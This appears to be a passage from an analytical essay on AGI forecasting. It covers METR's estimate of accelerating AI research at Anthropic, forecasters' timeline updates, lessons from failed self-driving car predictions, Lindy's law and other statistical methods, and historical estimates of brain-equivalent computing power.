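Most of the published evidence is a test score from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods, as Bot Mutiny reports, and only 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

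That last figure matters for dating AGI because a low baseline alone can make a ratio high. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's summary, published in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists Anthropic's unusually slow start among the reasons the estimate could be too high. It also lists reasons the estimate could be too low, such as signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently.

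Outsiders could hardly have seen the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly released models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. The continued acceleration appears only when the models Anthropic had not released are included. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared its findings with the public risk report Anthropic issued in August and judged that the report understated the acceleration.

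METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thought that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. Staff who used the strongest internal model said in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier, though METR called such reports hard to interpret.

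Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell exactly by how much.

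### From a doubled pace to a date

If a milestone is four years away at the old pace, it is two years away at twice that pace. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, it is 3.1 years away at the low end and 1.3 years away at the high end.

Feedback has a larger effect. If better AI speeds up AI research, the pace of progress keeps rising. Suppose it starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year. The four years of progress then take about 15 months, and ten years of progress take 26 months, compared with five years if the pace had stayed at twice the old rate. The date of a more distant milestone therefore depends more on whether the acceleration continues.

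Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speedup in algorithmic research. Growth in training computation had not sped up, so better algorithms had to account for all of the faster growth in effective compute. For that growth to double, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they had contributed half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they had contributed two-thirds. Cotra had not worked on METR's study or seen the redacted parts.

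Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour. She then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour multiplier has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months at this pace, AI may have been multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold.

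Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain the staff reported. The match is encouraging, but both numbers are uncertain. Her estimate starts from METR's doubling, and if the true increase is 1.4-fold, as it was when all developers' models were included, the same steps give a much smaller gain. If algorithms contributed half the earlier growth, they would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes a little over three times the labour before adjusting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

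By her argument, the feedback could fail if AI's help with research stopped growing, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find and progress would gradually slow again. She thinks it more reasonable to expect the help to keep growing as the models improve, and notes that extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Forecasters mainly need to know whether the acceleration compounds, and a single year of doubled progress is little evidence either way.

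### The forecasts that followed

Five days after METR's study came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the probability of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments substantially slow development, the absence of these systems at the end of 2027 will not refute them.

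This time the trend had changed. METR's figures imply that AI alone had raised the pace of progress about 1.7-fold, since AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the test-score estimate, or 0.72. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research had expected 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year, according to thezvi. In August the AI Futures Project had judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario. It now judged progress to be five months ahead of the scenario on this one measure.

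The paper uses several methods to estimate from the new evidence when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
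| Extend the extra research speed gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The agreement is again less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the methods draw on what METR or Anthropic reported about one company. The estimate in the last row also keeps only the model runs that match an event to which the model had given a chance below 4%. This assumes that the model is right and the event was a rare outcome, but the model may be wrong. A search for what had gone wrong with it reached no firm conclusion. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

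Thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also asks why METR's study changed people's views so much when Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own progress for months.

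OpenAI's published success rates are a better reason to doubt that research will be fully automated in 2027. By a rough calculation from those rates, its agents wouldn't complete half of month-long research tasks until around the spring of 2029. For full automation in 2027, progress would have to be much faster, or Anthropic would have to be far ahead of OpenAI. However, the calculation assumes the growth rate will stay constant, and the two sides disagree about whether it will.

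### How far apart other forecasters are

AI companies have been giving early dates for some time. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the best known of these predictions. According to the post, the prediction will probably have clearly failed by mid-2027. The post also criticises Anthropic for making some statements that seem to imply more than a 50% chance and others that don't. It guessed that AI might be making research engineering at AI companies about twice as fast by early 2027. If Cotra's tenfold figure is anywhere near right, that guess was too low, though Anthropic's prediction may still fail. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for building an AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast. Since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2028.

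On the forecasting website Metaculus, by contrast, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it was August 2028. The site defines this as a single system passing a list of tests. The median for the first general AI system, a more demanding target, was October 2032. These figures predate METR's study.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects AGI much later. In its April and May survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for a separate group of forecasters with strong track records is 2047.

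Some of this spread comes from definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median year for machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, while the median for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do their jobs, so the 69-year gap reflects the wording of the question more than any view about technology.

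The choice of threshold matters less when the trend is steep. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, a gap of 10.2 doublings, or about three and a half years at four months per doubling. The choice between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth made a larger difference to his forecast. The December 2025 corrections to the group's model made almost as large a difference, about three years. Over these 19 months, the dates moved mostly because forecasters changed their views of how fast AI was improving and how much it would help with its own research.

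Different definitions of AGI can't explain most of the gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The experts' AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, which is if anything easier than Kokotajlo's standard of matching top experts at virtually everything. Yet in December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 94% chance that AGI would exist by 2050, while the experts' figures imply roughly 40%, half of their 80%.

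The two forecasts are much closer for 2100, with the experts giving AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then and Kokotajlo giving it 94% or more. So they agree more on whether AGI will arrive than on when. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the forecasts of any two people who think AGI is possible will converge for later deadlines. They still disagree about the chance that AGI will not arrive this century, which the experts put at 20%, at least three times Kokotajlo's 6% or less.

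Forecasters who share a definition, a model and most of their evidence can still disagree about the late dates. The AI Futures forecasters published these dates for an automated coder in August 2026.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

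The earliest dates from Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland are five months apart, and their latest are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's results. Halstead thought its probability of nearly 90% by January 2035 was too confident and reduced it to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for possible shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had made the same kind of allowance in April 2025, when the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030. In August he wrote that he was glad he had.

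## Bottlenecks that nobody has foreseen

Lifland moved his dates later partly to allow for mistakes he had not yet found. The companies that announced dates for self-driving cars around 2015 made little such allowance. Their cars kept improving quickly by the usual measure, but the companies did not deliver the cars they had promised by those dates.

### The driverless car of 2020

At the 2015 TED conference, Chris Urmson, the director of Google's self-driving car project, said that his 11-year-old son was due to take his driving test in four and a half years and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) reported that he aimed to make the technology standard on the roads within five years. That December, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", by which he meant a car less likely to have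 an accident than a person (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). Fifteen months earlier he had said five or six years. Ford said that by 2021 it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals, which would at first carry ride-hailing passengers (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*).

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from the software. The table shows the average distance between disengagements for cars from Google's project, now the company Waymo. The first figure follows from a rate given by Waymo (2017). The others come from The Robot Report (2018), Waymo (2019) and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021).

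| Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1,250 |
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |

The distance Waymo's cars drove per disengagement grew 24-fold in five years, doubling every 13 months. The measures used for chess machines and fusion experiments doubled about every 20 months. Waymo improved every year, but unevenly, by 9% in 2017 and 127% in 2020. The 2020 figure is based on only 21 disengagements.

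When Ford invested in the start-up Argo AI in 2017, it expected to have driverless cars on the market by 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive. In 2020 Argo's test cars drove 10,519 miles per disengagement in California, the fifth-best figure among 29 companies, although it was based on only two disengagements. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped paying for Argo and it shut down. Fortune (2022) quotes Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, as saying that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off".

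### What the disengagement rate left out

Nobody had established how many miles per disengagement would be enough to remove the human driver. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Even at Waymo's low 2020 rate of one takeover every 29,945 miles, test drivers would have taken over about 9,000 times in that distance.

Some of those moments would have been harmless. In IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Bryant Walker-Smith of the University of South Carolina wanted to know how often the car could have dealt with the problem itself, for example by pulling over. The disengagement rate also depends on where a company tests. Waymo expected new disengagements whenever it entered unfamiliar territory, so a company could improve its rate by staying on easy roads. According to Crowe, after reporting its best figure yet, Waymo wrote that the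 rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance".

Much of the remaining difficulty lay in rare situations, which Waymo calls edge cases. Urmson told the TED audience about a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck. A person might meet a given kind of edge case once in a lifetime of driving or never, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet keeps running into new ones.

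Rare events also make it hard to prove that a car is safe. Musk expected regulators to accept driverless cars once it was "statistically clear" that they were safer than people. If a car has r fatal crashes per mile, then

chance of no fatal crash in M miles = e^(−rM)

If cars have r fatal crashes per mile, the probability of driving M miles without one is e^(−rM), which falls below 5% once M exceeds 3/r. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo's cars drove six million miles in 2018, and at that pace the test would have taken 50 years. Less serious crashes are more common, so companies can compare those much sooner. But after a major change to the software, somebody has to decide whether miles driven with the old version still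 count.

These obstacles were already known in 2015. Musk spoke of "8 billion corner cases" and allowed regulators an extra year, or five or more in some places. He still badly underestimated how long the obstacles would take to overcome, because he believed that Tesla had "all the pieces" and only had to refine them.

Driverless taxis did come, in limited areas. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from a couple of markets to 15. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), using the state regulator's data, reports that Waymo completed 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone in September, but that nearly half the miles its cars drove carried no passenger. In November, Waymo announced it was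 pulling its cars off all US freeways after traffic incidents, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

The reasons for delay have changed as well. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that the finance chief of Lyft, the ride-hailing company, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to scale meaningfully. He cited hardware, regulation, operational problems and a public backlash against AI over data centres and job losses. Forecasters in 2015 could have listed the first three, but it is hard to imagine any of them listing the backlash.

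People who predicted in 2015 that driverless taxis would arrive, without saying when, were right. To predict the date, they would have needed to know how long each obstacle would last, including any they had not thought of. AGI forecasters list money, chips, power and researchers as obstacles. They can estimate the delay from each of these, but have to allow for any others indirectly.

### Lindy's law

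One such method, Lindy's law, ignores the obstacles and looks only at the trend's age. It is the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago, and nobody would expect it to erupt again within the hour. The other erupted ten minutes ago, so another eruption within the hour seems quite likely.

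To get a formula, let a be the trend's present age and T the total time it will last. Suppose that the present moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's life. Then a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least x more years if T is at least a + x, which is the same as a/T being at most a/(a + x). So

chance of lasting at least x more years = a / (a + x)

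Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. It then has a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting two more years, and a 22% chance of ending sooner. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 10% chance of lasting another 63. (People often state the law as an average, but the average of this distribution is infinite, so the seven years are a median.)

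The derivation assumes that the forecaster knows only the trend's age and has come across the trend at a random moment. Neither assumption is quite true of AI, because forecasters know a good deal about chip factories, and people start to argue about a trend when it has become spectacular or begun to falter.

The starting date matters even more. Counted from 2017, when Alexander says the dramatic improvement began, the chance of the trend ending within two years is 18%. For the faster trend that began in 2024 it is about 50%, and for Kurzweil's century-old trend in computing speed per dollar it is 2%. These trends overlap, and the law gives no way to tell which one an AGI forecast depends on. The formula is also only one of the Pareto distributions. Another, which squares the 7/9, raises the 22% to 40%. Alexander admits that he does not know what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI.

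In 2018, somebody could have used the law to judge that Waymo's disengagement rate would probably keep improving, and it did. The predicted arrival dates for self-driving cars were still wrong, because they depended on requirements that the rate did not measure.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can instead list everything that has to happen before a deadline, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this for transformative AGI by 2043 and estimated its probability at less than 1%.

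Numbers that small are easy to reach. Ten steps with a 63% chance each give

0.63^10 = 0.01

The method does correct the common mistake of judging a plan by how likely each step looks on its own. Someone who listed six requirements for driverless cars by 2020 and gave each a 60% chance would have put the chance of meeting that date at under 5%.

Critics object that the steps are correlated. Multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already succeeded, and people find it hard to think that way. If researchers found the right algorithms, for example, investors would be much more willing to pay for factories and power stations. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI is easy, with each of ten steps having a 95% chance of success, or hard, with each having a 31% chance. A forecaster who looks at any one step will say 63%. But the chance that all ten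 succeed is 30%, thirty times the 1% that comes from multiplying ten 63% chances together.

Another objection is that a step may have more than one way of succeeding. If each step has a second way, independent of the first and just as likely, its probability rises from 63% to 86%, and the product rises from 1% to 23%. The product also depends on the number of steps. At 90% each, ten steps give 35% and twenty give 12%, and an author who splits each step in two may not think to raise the probabilities to match.

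A carefully built product can avoid these faults, but it still includes only the obstacles, and the ways around them, that its author thought of. Missing obstacles make the result too high, missing ways around them make it too low, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

### Adding a delay

The remaining method keeps the date that the trend gives and adds a delay that may or may not happen. Suppose the trend points to 2030 and the forecaster sees a 30% chance of a bottleneck that is on nobody's list. Its length follows an exponential distribution with a median of eight years, so people clear half of such bottlenecks within eight years, half of the rest within the next eight, and so on. Then

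chance that AGI arrives more than t years after 2030 = 0.3 × 2^(−t/8)

The median stays at 2030, because there is a 70% chance of no delay at all. The 90th percentile, the date by which AGI has a 90% chance of having arrived, is where the formula equals 0.1. That requires 2^(−t/8) to be one third, so

t = 8 × log2(3) = 12.7 years

and the 90th percentile moves from 2030 to about 2043. The average delay is 3.5 years. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

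| Chance of an unlisted bottleneck | Median delay if there is one | Median date | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | 2030 | 2030 |
| 30% | 8 years | 2030 | 2043 |
| 30% | 20 years | 2030 | 2062 |
| 60% | 8 years | 2032 | 2051 |
| 60% | 20 years | 2035 | 2082 |

A forecaster who quotes only a median can therefore leave out a substantial risk without changing the median. This depends a little on treating 2030 as exact. If the trend's date is equally likely to be anywhere from 2027 to 2033, the 30% risk moves the median to 2031 and leaves the 90th percentile where it was.

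Under an exponential distribution, the time already spent on a bottleneck doesn't change the expected remaining wait, so after ten years without a solution the median wait is still eight more years. But perhaps a bottleneck that has lasted ten years is likely to be a hard one. If the delay follows Lindy's law instead, with the same median of eight years, the 90th percentile moves only from 2043 to 2046, but the 95th moves from 2051 to 2070.

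If 2030 passes without AGI, such a forecaster must conclude that there was a bottleneck and move the median date back to at least eight years later than before. Outsiders may think the forecaster is postponing a failed prediction, as others have done, although the model has not changed.

There is no good source for the 30% or the eight years. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 30% chance of ending within three years, which would be before 2030, but the end of a trend is only one kind of bottleneck. Past cases do not supply a frequency either. Fusion has taken decades longer than forecasters expected, while computer chess took barely longer than they expected once they had a trend to extrapolate. People remember both cases because they are striking, and nobody has counted the ordinary ones in between.

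### Does a trend need an explanation?

Some sceptics think these adjustments concede too much. They argue that trends have causes, and that someone who cannot identify those causes has no reason to expect them to persist. Extrapolating almost any young, fast-growing quantity gives absurd results. Waymo's weekly rides grew about tenfold in two and a half years. At that pace they would reach 50 billion a week in about 2039, or six for every person on Earth. People know enough about taxis to rule this out. On this view, extrapolation seems more plausible for AI only because people know less about what general intelligence requires, which is a poor reason to trust it.

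The sceptics dislike Lindy's law for the same reason. Anyone who applied it to a play every evening would predict, on the night of the last performance, that the run was only half over.

Alexander agrees that it is best to understand the process behind a trend, as someone could have done for the air-speed record. His reply concerns people who are sure that AI will stop short of some alarming level. If they have a model, he asks what it assumes about data centres and algorithms and where it differs from models such as the AI Futures Project's. If they treat AI as a black box, he thinks they still need a default expectation, and he asks why it should not be Lindy's law.

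That seems a fair demand to make of a confident sceptic, because "all exponentials end" is no more specific about dates than "the exponential continues". The demand has less force against someone who says only that nobody knows the year, since that person isn't predicting that the trend will stop. The proposed default is also less favourable to early AGI than it may sound, as it gives a seven-year-old trend only a 29% chance of lasting until 2043.

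AI forecasters have part of a causal account. They can explain why computing power has grown and what might slow it, but they have much less to say about why more computing power keeps producing new abilities. Alexander himself says it is entirely opaque why scaling works and whether it might stop working.

### Surprises in the other direction

An allowance for unknown delays makes sense only if forecasters tend to predict progress too early. Over the past 18 months they have mostly predicted it too late, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he joined in August 2025.

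| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | most forecasters | reached in April 2026 |
| AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | most forecasters | 5.7% |
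| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

Todd's first two forecasts were higher than most people's. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded that its median expert was underestimating progress on benchmarks.

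The largest miss was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result and may need several years to do so. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a bottleneck between hard problems with known answers and problems that demand a new idea, but there seems not to have been one.

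These misses are not fully independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often assumed a rate between that trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend did last, which made many of the forecasts wrong at once.

Most of the forecasts were also about test scores and revenue, which trends measure directly. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Waymo's record showed the same pattern in 2020, when a measured quantity had improved quickly but everyday life had changed little. The mathematical results are the best evidence that high scores can lead to achievements beyond the tests themselves.

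A fair allowance for surprises should therefore include a chance that AGI arrives early, but the possible delay is much longer. If the expected date is four years away, faster progress can bring AGI forward by four years at most, while a bottleneck can delay it by 20 years or more.

### Which missing abilities would hold AGI back?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed several possible bottlenecks in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Models do not learn continually, as people do, because their underlying knowledge does not change after training. They lose track of information over long conversations and tasks. They are also inconsistent, and can solve difficult mathematical problems but still make elementary mistakes in logic. Hassabis considers solving these problems essential for AGI.

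He has named them, yet his forecasts for AGI have moved earlier. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away. By May he suggested about 2030, and he has since moved to 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide adds that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously.

A missing ability delays AGI only if AGI needs it, ordinary progress does not supply it, and nobody finds a way around it. Researchers could check whether consistency, for example, meets each of these conditions. On METR's curve, a model's 99% time horizon could be about 6.6 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If so, at four months per doubling, models would handle tasks of a given length with 99% reliability a little over two years after they do so with 50% reliability. Forecasters can add that lag to their predicted date. Consistency would be a true bottleneck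 if the 99% horizon stopped growing while the 50% horizon kept rising. The nearly flat 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks is a possible sign of this, but the estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.

Benchmarks mostly compare a model with a person who is also new to the job, so continual learning needs a different test. Researchers would need to give both the same job for several months and see whether the person pulls ahead. Suppose the person becomes ten times as fast as a new employee while the model does not improve. If speed on the job converts directly into task length, the model is 3.3 doublings behind, which would take 13 months to make up at the recent pace. If the gap kept widening despite new generations of models, continual learning would look much more like a real barrier.

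The test should also let the model use substitutes for continual learning. It might keep notes, or its developer might retrain it every few weeks on what it had done. If a model with good notes performs almost as well as the experienced employee, AGI doesn't need to learn continually the way humans do, just as Deep Blue didn't need to think about chess the way Kasparov did.

Researchers could test how much forgetting limits AI agents by having a human assistant remind them of every relevant fact they have lost. OpenAI's agents complete 35% of the research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. If the reminders raised that rate to 80%, forgetting would account for most of the failures. If they raised it only to 40%, most of the failures would have another cause, perhaps one that nobody has named yet, and better memory alone would bring AGI little closer.

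## Whether enough computing power makes AGI inevitable

Someone who cannot say which abilities AI still lacks may argue that enough computing power will supply them all. On this view, AGI must follow once computers pass some level, usually the speed of the human brain. The fastest computers passed most estimates of that speed between 2002 and 2018, so we can check what followed.

### Machines as fast as a brain

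Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14. This last step is the weakest, because it assumes that a piece of brain computes as much as a piece of retina of the same size. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate of 10^13, which he reached by counting neurons.

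In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. He predicted that by 2029 people would have largely mastered the software of intelligence and the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, uses a figure of 10^16 and gives a date of about 2023 for the $1,000 machine.

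For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would let a computer model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. He put less weight on scaling up from one region, as Moravec had done with the retina, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

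Another of his methods uses energy to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

If the brain must erase at least one bit for each useful FLOP, it does no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith does not consider this kind of argument conclusive. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

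The table shows when the fastest supercomputer passed each level. TOP500 (2008), which ranks these machines twice a year, reported that Roadrunner was the first to pass 10^15. R&D World's *A Look Back at Top #1 Systems on the TOP500 List* (2015) covers the record holders up to Tianhe-2.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | Operations per second | First machine to pass it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's earlier figure; bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | Earth Simulator | 2002 |
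| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Blue Gene/L | 2005 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | Roadrunner | 2008 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | K computer | 2011 |
| Kurzweil in Scientific American | 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2 | 2013 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | Summit | 2018 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | none | – |

AI data centres may already have passed even the last level. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the two largest have the computing power of 2.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the two sites together could reach about 2 × 10^21. (TOP500 tests machines on more precise arithmetic, which makes its figures lower.)

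None of these machines became an AGI, and no AGI has appeared in the 18 years since Roadrunner. Hardware as fast as a brain therefore does not produce AGI by itself.

### What the forecasters said would come next

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had claimed that. Moravec expected supercomputers to be fast enough within a decade, but thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful and cheaper. He thought AI would not arrive until the hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that robots with such hardware would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

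He also had an explanation for AI's slow start. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second because funding had shrunk and more research groups were sharing it. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he concluded that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines develop.

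His hardware date looks good. Carlsmith mentions a chip that performed 10^14 FLOP per second and cost about $10,000 in 2020. If prices halve every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, that much computing power will cost $1,000 in about 2028.

At the price of the same chip, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP per second in 2020, one 2,000th of what Kurzweil had forecast. Chips made for video games were cheaper per operation, but not thousands of times cheaper. The average personal computer he forecast for 2029 would be nine times as fast as LineShine, the Chinese machine that TOP500 (2026) ranks as the world's fastest.

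Kurzweil did treat software as a separate problem, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he calls it the more controversial half of his forecast. He expected to solve it by reverse-engineering the brain. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning, the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, so understanding of the brain would grow exponentially too. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this understanding in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. Today's leading AI systems do not come from scanned brains, so if AGI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, it will hardly be for the reasons he gave.

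A better defence is that cheap hardware made today's methods possible. Language models get their abilities from training, which Carlsmith points out takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image-recognition network needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19, a billion times more, to train. Roadrunner, at 10^15 FLOP per second, would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and about a trillion years to perform the 3 × 10^34 FLOP in Cotra's medium-horizon estimate. The speed of the brain was therefore the wrong threshold, and the absence of AGI in 2008 is little evidence against a higher one.

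But this defence changes the original claim, because the level that supposedly makes AGI inevitable is now an amount of training computation. Cotra's estimates of that amount span 13 orders of magnitude.

### Four claims under one word

People who call AGI inevitable may mean any of these:

- AGI needs a great deal of computing power.
- Given enough computing power, continued research will produce AGI.
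- If people keep up the effort, AGI will probably arrive.
- AGI will arrive whatever anyone does.

Moravec's history of AI and the recent growth in training computation both support the claim that AGI needs a lot of computing power, but neither shows how much. Carlsmith notes that it is easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. Chess programs, for example, eventually played at Deep Blue's level on a pocket device. A forecaster can use a trend in computing power to predict when lack of it will stop being an obstacle to AGI, but only if someone knows how much AGI needs.

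Research might still fail then. Even if it would succeed on a large enough computer, people might never build one, so the second claim does not imply the third.

### What brains and evolution prove

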